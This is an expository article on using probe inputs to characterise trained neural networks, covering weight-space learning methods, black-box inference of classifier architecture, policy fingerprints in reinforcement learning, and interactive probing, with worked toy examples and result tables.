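# Characterising neural networks with probe inputs, and the uses of this beyond explanation

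## What a probe input is, and how whole-model probing differs from layer probing

A probe input is an input fed to a trained neural network to learn something about the network, rather than to get useful work from it. For example, a phone's photo app sends a picture of a dog to an image classifier to sort the picture, but a researcher might send the same picture to fifty classifiers to find out which of them can tell one breed from another. Probe inputs can also be artificial. Random noise works for some purposes, and many probe inputs are patterns whose values were set by an optimisation procedure. The response is whatever the researcher records while the network processes the probe input, which may be the final output or values computed along the way.

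Interpretability researchers use a network's responses to explain what its parts do. Other researchers use them to estimate a network's accuracy without test data, to infer what data it was trained on, to look for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular pattern in the input sets off), or to identify which language model an online service uses. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) counts more than a million networks on public hubs such as Hugging Face, and *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) describes most of these models as undocumented. Someone who downloads one often cannot test it in the ordinary way, because that requires labelled examples of the task, and they may not know what the task is.

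### Moving the input instead of the weights

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The values between the input and the output are hidden activations, one for each hidden unit. In an image classifier, the output is usually a list of logits, one raw score for each class. A two-layer network computes f(x) = W₂ relu(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

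A very small network will serve as an example throughout. It has one input number, two hidden units and no biases. The hidden units compute relu(x) and relu(−x), and the output weights are 2 and 3, so that

f(x) = 2·relu(x) + 3·relu(−x).

At x = 1, the hidden activations are 1 and 0, and the output is 2. At x = −1, they are 0 and 1, and the output is 3.

Developers train networks by gradient descent. A program calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. The same calculus gives the slope of the output with respect to the input, so the program can also hold the weights fixed and change the input. In the small network, the slope at x = 1 is 2. To increase the output, the program adds 0.1 times the slope to the input, which moves the input from 1 to 1.2 and the output from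 2 to 2.4, while the weights stay at 2 and 3. With an image, the same procedure changes thousands of pixel values at once.

The experimenter chooses what the optimiser should improve. One use in interpretability is feature synthesis, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes as a search for inputs that maximise the activation of one component, subject to some constraint such as consistency with a generative model. The small network shows why a constraint helps, since its output grows without limit as x grows. In weight-space learning, the branch of machine learning in which each data point is a whole trained network, the researcher instead wants inputs whose responses tell networks apart. The optimiser carries the prediction error back through each frozen network to adjust the values of the probe input, which requires access to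 the inside of the networks used for training. Applying the finished probe inputs to a new network requires only black-box access, meaning the ability to run it and look at its outputs.

### Where the input enters and where the response comes from

The word "probing" has at least three senses in this literature, and the noun "probe" changes its meaning from one to another.

In natural language processing, a probe is a small classifier. In Belinkov's formal version (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021), an input x runs through a model f, and a separate classifier g tries to predict a property z from the representation f_l(x) at some layer l. In his example, f judges the sentiment of a text, while g tries to recover parts of speech from one of f's layers. If g succeeds, the layer carries information about grammar. In weight-space learning, the probe is the input, and the classifier that works on the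 network's responses has no special name, though "property predictor" is convenient. In ProbeX, a method by Horwitz and colleagues, the probe is also an input, but it is a learned vector that passes through a single weight matrix from the middle of the network, and the rest of the network doesn't run.

Belinkov's setting and weight-space learning both use the word "probe", but they also differ in what they predict. A probing classifier takes many inputs to one network and predicts a property of each input, such as whether a word is a noun. In weight-space learning, a property predictor uses the same few inputs across many networks to predict a property of each network, such as its accuracy.

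These methods differ in where the input enters the network, where the researcher reads the response, and how the researcher chose the input. The table below compares five methods on these points. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, matches hidden units to visual concepts. Neural Graphs, from *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues, 2024), mainly reads weights. It has an option called probe features, which feeds learned inputs into the front of the network and records the value at every hidden unit as well as the output.

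| Method | Input enters at | Response read at | Choice of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned-probe methods of weight-space learning, such as ProbeGen | the network's own input | the final output | optimised |
| Network Dissection | the network's own input | hidden units | natural images with concept labels |
| Probing classifiers | the network's own input | hidden activations of one layer | natural examples with labels for the property |
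| Neural Graphs with probe features | the network's own input | every hidden unit and the output | optimised |
| Single-layer probing (ProbeX) | one weight matrix | the same weight matrix | optimised |

The last column lists only some of the possible entries. Researchers also use random inputs, and in interactive probing each new input depends on the responses to earlier ones.

Four of the five rows are cases of whole-model probing, although only the first takes its response from the output alone. Probing is "whole-model" when the input enters at the front of the network and travels through the network's own layers, wherever the researcher reads the result. An activation in layer 3 depends only on the first three layers, so the computation could stop there, but the network still produced that activation from an actual input.

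Single-layer probing lacks that guarantee, as the small network shows. Multiplying its output weights, 2 and 3, by the vector (1, 1) gives a response of 5. This is a true fact about the weight matrix, but no input x produces the hidden activations (1, 1), because relu(x) and relu(−x) are never both positive.

Horwitz and colleagues make this distinction in their review of earlier work, where they observe that researchers in mechanistic interpretability also use probes, but until then had passed them only through the entire model and not through single layers. Among the works they cite are Network Dissection and a paper on Rosetta Neurons, which are units that many different vision models share. Both works examine hidden units, so the remark describes what the probes pass through and does not specify where the response is read. Horwitz and colleagues later say that probing methods have traditionally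 dealt only with a model's inputs and outputs, which fits the probing methods of weight-space learning but would be false of Network Dissection.

"Mechanistic" is also ambiguous. Sharkey and colleagues use it for research into the mechanisms by which a network generalises, most of which involves running the network and examining its activations, and they concede that other writers use the term inconsistently. In *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024) call a method mechanistic if it takes the weights themselves as input data, and functionalist if it has no direct access to the weights and deals only with the function they define. Network Dissection is early mechanistic interpretability in Sharkey and colleagues' sense, but under Herrmann and colleagues' definitions it is neither mechanistic nor functionalist, because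 it examines the network's internals without treating the weights as data.

Horwitz and colleagues call ProbeX a blend of Herrmann's two categories, which seems right. The most recent survey of the field, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses "model-based" and "model-free" for roughly the same split and classifies ProbeX as model-free. That classification is hard to defend, because the survey recommends model-free methods when the weights are unavailable, and ProbeX requires a weight matrix.

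### Reading the weights directly

One can also learn about a network without probe inputs, by reading its weights. Kahana and colleagues compare this to static analysis of an unknown program, which examines the binary code without running it. They compare probing to dynamic analysis, which runs the code on chosen inputs and observes the outputs. Methods that read weights are the main alternatives to probing in weight-space learning.

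*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) set the early benchmark. They trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, roughly 30,000 on each of four datasets, with random training settings. Every network had the same design and 4,970 weights. For each of a network's four layers, they computed seven statistics (the mean, the variance, and the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles), separately for the main weights and the biases. This gives 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers per network. A predictor built from decision trees estimated test accuracy from these numbers. Later papers call this method StatNN. On networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it reached an R² of 0.984, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same kind of predictor reached 0.970 from all 4,970 raw weights.

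Those scores are remarkable, but some of the R² probably reflects how easy it is to recognise a training run that failed outright. The most common accuracy on CIFAR-10 was around 10%, which is what guessing would give, and the best network reached only 56%. Unterthiner and colleagues also grant that testing each network on held-out data would be a very strong baseline. They did not use data because they hoped to learn something about training from the structure of the weights.

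It is harder to tell from a network's weights what it computes than how well its training went, mainly because of permutation symmetry. The small network's weights, with input weights first, are (1, −1, 2, 3). Swapping the two hidden units, along with their output weights, gives (−1, 1, 3, 2). All four entries have changed, but the network still outputs 2 at x = 1 and 3 at x = −1, because the order in which the hidden units' contributions are added doesn't affect the sum. Ordinary arithmetic therefore works badly on these lists. Averaging the two gives (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5), a network that outputs zero for every input.

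Each network in Unterthiner's collection has three layers of 16 interchangeable filters. Each layer's filters can be ordered in about 2 × 10¹³ ways, so every function in the collection has around 9 × 10³⁹ equivalent weight lists from reordering alone. A predictor that takes the flattened list as input has to learn from examples that all of these lists describe the same network. Networks have other symmetries too. With relu, doubling a hidden unit's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the output. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change a classifier's probabilities, so a researcher who records probabilities instead of logits will miss that difference.

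Much of the appeal of layer statistics is that they do not change when units change places, but they do not record which weight connects to which. If we exchange the output weights of the small network and leave the input weights alone, the list becomes (1, −1, 3, 2). Every layer statistic stays the same, but the network now outputs 3 at x = 1, so a single probe input exposes the change. Herrmann and colleagues state that networks with identical layer statistics may behave differently. They contrast these statistics with the flattened list, which loses no information but makes identical networks look different.

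How much this matters depends on what one wants to predict. Kahana and colleagues tested StatNN on implicit neural representations, tiny networks that each store one image as a function from pixel coordinates to pixel values. StatNN identified the handwritten digit a network stored 39.8% of the time, while Neural Graphs, without its probe features, reached 92.3% from the same weights. Horwitz and colleagues used StatNN to predict which half of 100 image classes a large vision model had learned in fine-tuning. With chance at 0.50, it scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on the three groups of vision transformers and 0.63 on a group of convolutional networks.

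Neural Graphs does better because it keeps the connections and drops only the order of the neurons. Kofinas and colleagues turn a network into a graph in which every neuron is a node, every bias is a number attached to a node, and every weight is a number attached to the edge between two nodes. They process this graph with a graph neural network, a kind of model that updates every node from its neighbours by the same rule, so the order of the nodes makes no difference. The small network becomes four nodes, with one path running through the weights 1 and 2 and another through −1 and 3. Swapping the hidden units gives the same graph, but swapping only the output weights puts 1 and 3 on the same path, which gives a different graph. The order of the input and output nodes does matter, because each input might stand for a particular pixel, for example. Each of these nodes therefore gets its own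 learned label, while all the hidden nodes in a layer share one.

Metanetworks are models that take other networks' weights as input, and only some of them are graph-based. DWSNets and Neural Functional Networks, both from 2023, build the reordering symmetry of hidden units into their layers through a fixed pattern of weight sharing. In Herrmann's comparison of six designs, DWSNet was the only one that ignored the order of hidden units and could still, in theory, approximate any function of the weights. However, according to Kofinas and colleagues, the sharing pattern has to be reworked by hand for each new architecture. ScaleGMN, another graph method in Han and colleagues' survey, accounts for rescaling symmetry as well as reordering symmetry.

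The graph approach scales poorly to large networks. Horwitz and colleagues report that its computational requirements grow with the square of the number of neurons. When they adapted Neural Graphs to vision transformers, they had to limit it to one layer at a time to fit a 24-gigabyte graphics card, and the results were close to chance. A competing team's adaptation is not the best test of a method, but the quadratic growth follows from the design.

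### The general form

Whole-model probing with outputs as responses avoids the ordering problem without any special architecture. The pixels of an image come in the same order for every network, and so do the logits, as long as the networks share a list of classes. Only the hidden units are free to change places, and nobody looks at them. For a network f and k probe inputs p₁ to pₖ, Kahana and colleagues write the prediction as

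ŷ = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(pₖ)),

where C is the property predictor and ŷ is its estimate of some fact about f, such as its accuracy or its training dataset. The researcher starts with a collection of networks for which that fact is known. An optimiser then adjusts C and the probe inputs together so as to reduce the prediction error over the collection, and never touches the networks. At the end the probe inputs are fixed. A new network has to process each of them once (64 or 128 of them, in the experiments of Kahana and colleagues), and C does the rest.

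Horwitz and colleagues use a slightly more specific version, in which a separate encoder processes each response, the encodings are summed into one description of the model, and a final layer turns that description into a prediction. Their f can be a whole network or a single weight matrix, so the same algebra and the same term cover both whole-model and single-layer probing. However, single-layer probing loses the protection against reordering hidden units. Multiplying the small network's output weights by the vector (1, 0) gives 2, but after the hidden units are swapped it gives 3, even though the network still computes the same function. The swap also changes the hidden activations at x = 1 from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which causes the same problem when comparing networks. Neural Graphs avoids this problem by keeping each activation attached to its own node.

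The formula does not specify which probe inputs to use, and its usefulness depends on that choice. Suppose a collection contains networks of the form a·relu(x) + b·relu(−x), where a and b vary between networks. The outputs at 1 and −1 are a and b, which fully determine the network. If the probe inputs are 1 and 2 instead, the outputs are a and 2a, and no predictor can recover b from them.

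## The case for judging a network by its outputs on learned inputs

Someone who downloads an image classifier wants to know which pictures it will get wrong, and doesn't care whether hidden unit 7 or hidden unit 12 responds to fur. This intuition underlies what Herrmann and colleagues call the functionalist approach. On this view, a network's weights matter only because they determine its outputs, so the obvious way to learn about a network is to run it.

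A property predictor that uses only a network's outputs avoids permutation symmetry and works regardless of the network's size. A ten-class classifier produces ten logits whether it has five thousand weights or five billion, so one predictor can compare networks with quite different architectures. Probing also takes little computation, because running a classifier on 100 probe inputs is the same work as classifying 100 pictures. Kahana and colleagues report that their own probing method, ProbeGen, uses between 1/30 and 1/1,000 of the arithmetic that other leading approaches need.

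Kahana and colleagues use their comparison with unknown software to argue that probing is underused. They observe that running a program is the more common approach in software analysis, and often the more successful one, while researchers who study collections of neural networks have mostly read the weights. The comparison also points to a weakness of probing, since a program can pass every test and still misbehave on an input that nobody tried, which is how a backdoor in a neural network works.

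### Joint training of the inputs and the predictor

Judging a network by its outputs doesn't help if the probe inputs are badly chosen. The functionalist approach therefore optimises the inputs together with the predictor. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, compare this to a teacher assessing many students, who has to learn both which questions to ask and how to score the answers.

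With a collection of labelled networks ready, training begins from probe inputs that are random noise or ordinary examples. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of networks from the collection and runs each one on the current probe inputs.
2. It joins each network's responses into one list and passes the list to the predictor, which estimates the property.
3. It compares the estimates with the known values and calculates the error.
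4. It works backwards from the error by the chain rule, first through the predictor and then through each frozen network, until it has the slope of the error with respect to every value in the probe inputs.
5. It adjusts the predictor and the probe inputs, and leaves the networks as they were.

Two tiny networks of the form a·relu(x) + b·relu(−x) illustrate step 4 numerically. The first has a = 2 and b = 3, and the second has a = 5 and b = 1. The property to predict is b, and the single probe input, p, starts at −0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the predictor is fixed and uses the network's output as its estimate.

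The outputs at −0.5 are 1.5 and 0.5, but the correct values are 3 and 1. For the first network, the slope of the squared error with respect to p is 2 × (1.5 − 3) × (−3) = 9. The last factor, −3, is the slope of the network's output with respect to p, calculated through the frozen weights. For the second network, the slope of the squared error is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × (−1) = 1. The average of the two is 5, so subtracting 0.1 times this average moves p from −0.5 to −1. At −1, the outputs are exactly 3 and 1. The output at p now gives b for every network of this form, including those outside the collection.

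However, the starting point matters. If p starts at 0.5, the outputs depend only on a. With small steps, p settles near 0.38, where the average squared error is still about 2.9. It never becomes negative, because the error rises as p approaches zero. This is one reason to use dozens of probe inputs with random starting values instead of a single probe.

### Inferring how a developer built a closed classifier

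The owner of a commercial image classifier may let customers submit pictures but keep the architecture and training procedure secret. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) investigated how much of this information someone could infer from the outputs.

Oh and colleagues needed a large collection of networks, so they chose a task on which training is quick, recognising the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Their classifiers shared a basic convolutional architecture but differed in number of layers, activation function, optimisation algorithm and portion of the training data used, among other things. The combinations of settings, with a thousand random seeds for each, gave 18,144,000 possible networks. They trained 10,000 of these at about five minutes each, which took 40 days of GPU time. They then discarded every network with a validation accuracy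 below 98% and added ensembles of the rest, for a total of 11,282. The results are more convincing because all of these networks performed well. In the collection of Unterthiner and colleagues, a predictor could gain a lot by recognising failed training runs.

Oh and colleagues trained their predictors on 5,000 of these networks and tested them on 1,000 others, which they treated as black boxes. They compared three methods. The simplest, kennen-o, sends 100 ordinary digit images to the network and trains a predictor on the output probabilities, while the other two optimise the images.

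The first of these, kennen-i, uses a single image and no separate predictor. It optimises the image so that the digit the classifier outputs reveals the attribute. To detect max-pooling, a step that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch, it searches for an image that networks with max-pooling label "1" and networks without it label "0".

The second, kennen-io, optimises 100 images together with a predictor. It first trains the predictor alone on ordinary images for 200 passes through the collection. For another 200 passes, it alternates between adjusting the images and the predictor, switching every 50 passes. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for seven of the 12 attributes and the average for all 12.

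| Attribute | Chance | kennen-o (100 natural images) | kennen-i (1 optimised image) | kennen-io (100 optimised images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling or not | 50.0 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Size of convolution filters | 50.0 | 84.6 | 88.5 | 97.7 |
| Activation function | 25.0 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 88.4 |
| Optimisation algorithm | 33.3 | 71.8 | 45.7 | 79.3 |
| Batch size in training | 33.3 | 50.4 | 37.0 | 54.3 |
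| Portion of the training data | 14.3 | 90.0 | 29.3 | 95.6 |
| Ensemble or single network | 50.0 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 60.2 |
| Average of all 12 attributes | 34.9 | 73.4 | 52.7 | 80.1 |

The most surprising result here is that kennen-i can tell whether a network uses max-pooling 94.8% of the time from one image and the single digit the network returns. The method does much worse on attributes with no obvious connection to the spatial structure of an image, and it can't handle an attribute with more than ten possible values, because there are only ten digits.

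Optimising the images raised the average by nearly seven points, but the choice of natural images had little effect. Oh and colleagues tried 100 random sets of natural images, and kennen-io beat every one. Kahana and colleagues did not find this advantage over unlearned inputs for ordinary learned probes on their own benchmarks.

The form of the output mattered more than either. When kennen-o received only the most likely digit for each of its 100 natural images, its average accuracy fell from 73.4% to 39.5%, barely above chance. With only the least likely digit, it reached 54.4%. Good classifiers nearly all agree about which digit an image shows, so the top answer does little to distinguish them. They differ in how they rank the wrong answers.

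Oh and colleagues also tested black boxes that differed from the training collection. In one test, they trained the predictor on networks with two or three layers of each type and tested it on networks with four. On the remaining attributes, kennen-io kept 80.7% of its usual margin over chance. In the hardest test, where the black boxes used an unfamiliar optimisation algorithm and batch size, it kept 70.0%.

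There is less evidence for larger networks. Oh and colleagues took 19 public classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and predicted which of five architecture families each belonged to. With 100 natural images, kennen-o was right 90.4% of the time, where chance would give 20%. They then used the prediction to attack the classifiers with images altered almost invisibly to cause errors. Images aimed at the predicted family fooled the target 85.7% of the time, a modest improvement on the 82.2% for images aimed at several families at once.

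Later work has concentrated on the restrictive assumption that whoever trains the collection has the same training data as the owner of the black box. *DREAM* (2023) calls this a significant limit because outsiders can rarely obtain the training data of a model on a public platform. It proposes a predictor that still works when the black box and the collection learned from different kinds of data. *DREAM* (2024) pursues the same goal by looking for features of the outputs that stay constant across those kinds of data. It still assumes that the attacker can see the full output probabilities, and the results of Oh and colleagues show how much this access matters.

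### Predicting a policy's score, then raising it

In reinforcement learning, the network is a policy, which takes a description of the current situation, called the state, and outputs an action. The policy's return is the total reward it collects over an episode. Measuring the return directly means running the policy in its environment many times, which can be slow.

Reinforcement learning programs usually estimate returns with a value function, which covers many states but only one policy, so it goes out of date when the policy changes. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) instead trains one predictor to estimate the return of many policies from their actions in a small, fixed set of learned states. The paper calls these "probing states" and the resulting list of actions the policy's fingerprint. The predictor divides the range of possible returns into equal intervals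 and assigns a probability to each, rather than outputting a single number.

For a linear policy, fingerprinting is equivalent to reading the weights. The policy multiplies the state s by a weight vector θ, so its action is θᵀs. If the columns of a matrix φ are n probing states, the fingerprint is θᵀφ. If a network instead takes θ as input and has n units in its first layer, that layer computes θᵀW, where W is its weight matrix. The two are identical when φ = W. The equivalence disappears when the policy has more layers, and Harb and colleagues expected fingerprints to do better than weights in that case.

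The researchers tested whether a predictor of a policy's return could guide the search for better policies in Cart Pole, where a program pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. They generated 1,000 random policies and ran each for 100 episodes, but trained the predictor only on policies with a return of at most 30, out of a maximum of 100. They then froze the predictor and the probing states and adjusted the weights of a new policy to raise its predicted return. For linear policies, a predictor that read the flattened weights and one that read the policy's outputs on the probing states both led to returns of around 70. For policies with a hidden layer of 30 units, the predictor that read the flattened weights failed. The one that used 20 probing states, which gave a fingerprint of 40 numbers, led to near-optimal policies from all five starting points, even though it had been trained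 only on poor policies.

The further this search moves the policy from the training examples, the less reason there is to trust the predicted score, and gradient ascent will follow any error that raises it. Harb and colleagues recommend limiting the number of steps and occasionally checking that real performance is still rising. Their published procedure measures the true return after every step and keeps the best policy, so it needs new data to decide when to stop, though not to compute the steps.

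On Swimmer, a simulated task in which a jointed worm has to move forward, all five of their policies beat the published scores of three leading algorithms, and the best reached a return of about 250. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rival algorithms give less weight to later rewards, which Harb and colleagues themselves identify as a handicap on Swimmer. Their method also needed 2,000 policies with 500 episodes each, a million episodes in total, before the ascent began.

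Faccio and colleagues removed the need for a ready-made collection. Their program makes a small random change to the current policy, runs it for one episode and stores the result. It then uses the stored results to update the predictor and the probing states, improves the policy by gradient ascent on the predicted return, and repeats. The policies have about 70,000 weights, but the predictor receives only their actions in 200 probing states. They compared the method with Augmented Random Search (ARS), which tries random changes to the weights, and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard method that learns an ordinary value function. The table shows the final average return, with the standard deviation, on six simulated control tasks.

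| Task | Fingerprints | ARS | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 349 ± 60 | 342 ± 21 | 129 ± 25 |
| Hopper | 2,969 ± 165 | 2,340 ± 199 | 1,634 ± 1,036 |
| Walker | 2,333 ± 343 | 1,488 ± 961 | 2,432 ± 1,330 |
| Ant | 1,549 ± 240 | 1,697 ± 225 | 466 ± 716 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,067 ± 820 | 2,497 ± 611 | 10,695 ± 1,358 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 7,649 ± 2,640 | 4,515 ± 2,733 | 7,377 ± 3,770 |

Fingerprinting is competitive on most of these tasks, although several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. It clearly fails only on HalfCheetah. According to Faccio and colleagues, this is because DDPG can assign credit to parts of an episode, while their predictor learns only from the total reward.

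Faccio and colleagues also show how little information a predictor may need. They hand-picked three of the learned probing states for Swimmer and recorded what an optimal policy did in each. They then trained a new, randomly initialised policy to reproduce just those three actions. It achieved a return of 355, against 364 for the original. On Hopper, five states were enough to reach 2,200, against 2,450. They conclude only that some popular benchmarks require few crucial decisions. Walker, by contrast, needed at least 50 probing states for a return above 2,000.

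The learned states can themselves be informative. In Hopper, the program found a position in which doing nothing leads to an immediate fall, but a single good action keeps the robot upright. In Ant, it set components 28 to 111 of the state almost exactly to zero, because a bug in the simulator caused every contact force to be reported as zero. Other learned states, including two of the five for Hopper, are physically impossible.

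Faccio and colleagues also applied the method to MNIST, with a digit classifier as the policy and its negative error as the return. The probing images started as noise and gradually developed shapes resembling digits. The classifier reached 82.5% accuracy with 10 probing images and 87% with 50, although it learned only from the predicted score. In a second experiment, the predictor trained only on classifiers with at most 12% accuracy, where guessing gives about 10%. Gradient ascent on its predictions raised a new classifier's accuracy to around 65%. The predictions were fairly accurate for the first 80 steps and then got worse. This shows that the responses of many bad networks contain enough information to build a much better one. The method is still a poor way to train a digit classifier, because anyone with the labelled images can easily pass 98%.

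Because the predictor does not take the weights as input, it can also guide a policy with a different architecture. Faccio and colleagues trained a predictor on policies with two hidden layers and then used it, without further training, to improve a linear policy. The linear policy reached a return of 345, close to the return of 360 for the best policy in the training data.

Other researchers have since used fingerprints for purposes beyond evaluation. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) describes a network that generates the weights of new policies and learns from a fingerprint-based predictor. The predictor's output depends on a policy's actions in the probing states, so the generator gets no training signal for weight changes that leave those actions the same. It therefore ignores the many ways of rewriting a policy without changing its behaviour. *Deterministic Exploration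 via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) applies fingerprints to networks that estimate the value of each available action. It joins these estimates into a list instead of the actions, and the method is otherwise unchanged.

### Inputs that depend on earlier responses

All this work uses the same probing states for every policy. Faccio and colleagues consider this a limitation, because different policies may call for different states. A doctor starts with one or two tests and uses the results to choose the next, rather than ordering the same twenty tests for every patient.

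Schmidhuber (2015), in *On Learning to Think*, had already proposed a system that works this way. It has two recurrent networks, which process sequences one element at a time and keep a memory between steps. The world model learns to predict what will happen in an environment. The controller chooses actions and learns to send queries to the world model and use the responses. Schmidhuber justified this design with algorithmic information theory. Let p be the program in the trained world model and q a program that the controller needs. K(q | p) is the length of the shortest program that computes q with p available. If that program is much shorter than any that computes q from scratch, the controller should learn to exploit the world model. The report contained no experiments, and Schmidhuber's aim was to make the controller more capable rather than to describe the world model. Faccio and colleagues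 and Herrmann and colleagues, in papers that Schmidhuber co-authored, both cite the report as a precursor of their methods.

How much interactive probing helps depends on the networks, and an example with a binary tree shows how large the benefit can be.

A binary tree with ten levels of branching has 1,024 leaves, so the paths from its root to its leaves can define a set of 1,024 functions, one per path. A query names a branching point. The function returns "left" or "right" to show which way its path goes from that point, or "off the path" if its path doesn't go through it. An adaptive questioner starts at the root, follows each answer to the next branching point, and after ten queries reaches the leaf that identifies the function.

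Someone who has to write down all the queries in advance can't choose each one based on earlier responses. Consider two leaves that share the same lowest branching point. Their paths are identical until the final turn, so the two functions give the same response to every query except the one about that point. A fixed list that omits that query can't distinguish them. There are 512 such points, so the list must include them all. These are also sufficient, because exactly one of them will return a direction. In general, a tree of depth d takes d adaptive queries or 2^(d−1) fixed ones. At depth 20, that is 20 adaptive queries or 524,288 fixed ones.

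Herrmann and colleagues prove three propositions about this kind of problem. They consider a set D of functions that always produce an output, no two of which behave identically. An "interrogator" knows the whole set and must determine which member it has black-box access to.

The first proposition is that |D| − 1 queries are always enough to identify a function in D, where |D| is the number of functions in the set. Any two functions in D differ on at least one input, so some query always splits the set into two smaller groups. Further queries split these groups until each contains one function. The splits form a binary tree with |D| leaves and therefore |D| − 1 branching points, each with its own query. An interrogator can write down all of these queries in advance and identify the function by submitting them.

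According to the second proposition, interaction doesn't improve this bound in the worst case. Suppose function i returns 0 for input i and returns every other input unchanged. If the interrogator submits 5 and receives 5, it has ruled out only function 5. In the worst case, it must test all but one of the candidates, whatever order it chooses.

The third proposition is that for some sets an interactive interrogator needs exponentially fewer queries than a fixed list. The proof uses artificial languages with k letters, in which fixed offsets determine how often each letter appears relative to the first. If each offset has M possible values, an interactive interrogator can build a valid string one letter at a time with at most M(k − 1) queries, while a fixed list needs M^(k−1) − M². For four letters and six possible values per offset, that is at most 18 queries for the interactive interrogator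 and 180 for the fixed list.

These results concern the number of queries and assume that the interrogator can work out the best query to submit next. A neural network has to learn to do this by gradient descent, and it may not succeed.

### Six ways of describing a recurrent network

To test the theory in practice, Herrmann and colleagues built two collections, each containing 1,000 LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. Each network has two layers with 32 hidden values per layer. They saved each network at nine points during training.

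The networks in the first collection generate strings from languages like those in the proof. Every string has n copies of the letter a, followed by copies of b, c and d, whose counts differ from n by fixed offsets between −3 and 2. With offsets of 1, −1 and 2, for example, the shortest string is "abbddd" and the next is "aabbbcdddd". There are 6³ = 216 such languages, and each network learned one. The networks in the second collection classify MNIST digits, receiving each digit as a sequence of 49 small tiles. Each network saw the digits rotated by its own random angle.

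Herrmann and colleagues compared six encoders, each of which turns a network into a description of 16 numbers. Four take the network's weights as input. Three of these (layer statistics, flattened weights and DWSNet) are familiar from work on ordinary networks. The fourth, the parameter transformer, treats each neuron's weights as one element of a sequence. The other two encoders use probing. The non-interactive encoder feeds every network the same learned sequences, while the interactive encoder uses its own recurrent network to produce each new input from the responses so far.

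They first trained the encoders without labels. A second network, the emulator, received the 16 numbers and had to imitate the original network, which it can do well only if the numbers capture what the original does. The table gives the emulation error on validation data, averaged over 15 training runs.

| Encoder | Works from | Error, languages | Error, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | weights | 0.051 | 0.039 |
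| Flattened weights | weights | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Parameter transformer | weights | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| DWSNet | weights | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Non-interactive probing | outputs | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Interactive probing | outputs | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Probing clearly outperforms the four encoders that read weights on both collections, even though three of those four can in theory approximate any function of the weights, and a probing encoder can't distinguish two networks that compute the same thing in different ways. The main difficulty in practice seems to be finding the relevant information in the weights. However, the test suits probing, because an emulator has to reproduce a network's outputs, and a probing encoder works from those outputs.

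The advantage of interaction on the languages is less certain from these numbers alone, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.008 to 0.022 for interactive probing and 0.019 to 0.029 for non-interactive). The strings that the emulators generated are better evidence, since only the descriptions from interactive probing allowed an emulator to match the original networks' rate of correct strings.

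Herrmann and colleagues then used the descriptions to predict facts about the networks, including some whose tasks the encoders had not seen in their first stage of training. These held-out tasks covered certain languages, and rotations between 312 and 360 degrees. The researchers trained the final predictor on half of the networks with these tasks, so the test measured how well the descriptions transfer to new tasks, not whether the predictor could work without any examples.

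The best method depended on the property being predicted. Interactive probing with the first stage of training was far better than every other method at identifying a network's language. Both kinds of probing beat the encoders that read weights at estimating the rotation of the digits. But DWSNet was the most consistent at predicting the digit classifiers' accuracy, the stage of training they had reached, and the gap between their performance on training data and on new data. This is plausibly because the length and success of training leave direct traces in the weights, while the task is clearest in behaviour. The functionalist case is therefore strongest when the question is what a network has learned to do.

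Herrmann and colleagues also examined the inputs that interactive probing had learned to produce. When they tested a network with offsets of −3, −1 and 1, the encoder fed it valid strings from that network's language. This is essentially the strategy from the proof, although nobody had programmed it.

The main difficulty is unstable training. One probing sequence is enough in principle, since the best of 15 runs with a single sequence achieved a very low error on the languages, but many other runs did not. Using more sequences in parallel made training more reliable, and the standard setup has eight. Sequences of seven steps were too short for the encoder to learn anything useful. Twenty-two steps were enough for every language, and longer sequences brought no improvement and sometimes made training less stable.

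The type of training signal also matters. When Herrmann and colleagues skipped the emulation stage and trained the encoders directly to estimate the rotation of the digits, non-interactive probing did best, ahead of interactive probing. They suspect that a single label per network provides too little feedback for learning a good sequence of questions. An emulator, by contrast, has to match the network's output at every step, so each of its mistakes provides feedback about what information the encoder failed to extract.

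## The case for reading hidden units while inputs pass through the network

Two dog classifiers may give the same labels to every photograph a researcher has, although one recognises bulldogs by their faces and the other by the beach behind them. Their outputs will differ on a photograph of a bulldog in the snow, so outputs are in principle enough to tell the two apart, but only if the researcher thinks to test one. Interpretability researchers argue that examining hidden units can help them choose what to test. If the score for "bulldog" depends on a unit that responds to sand, that unit's activations will be highest over the sand, even in the beach photographs the researcher already has.

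The argument assumes that a network's parts have roles, and that running the network on actual inputs reveals them. Both assumptions hold for the two-unit network. Its outputs at 1 and −1 are consistent with many functions, but its hidden activations at those inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), suggest that one unit handles positive inputs and the other negative ones.

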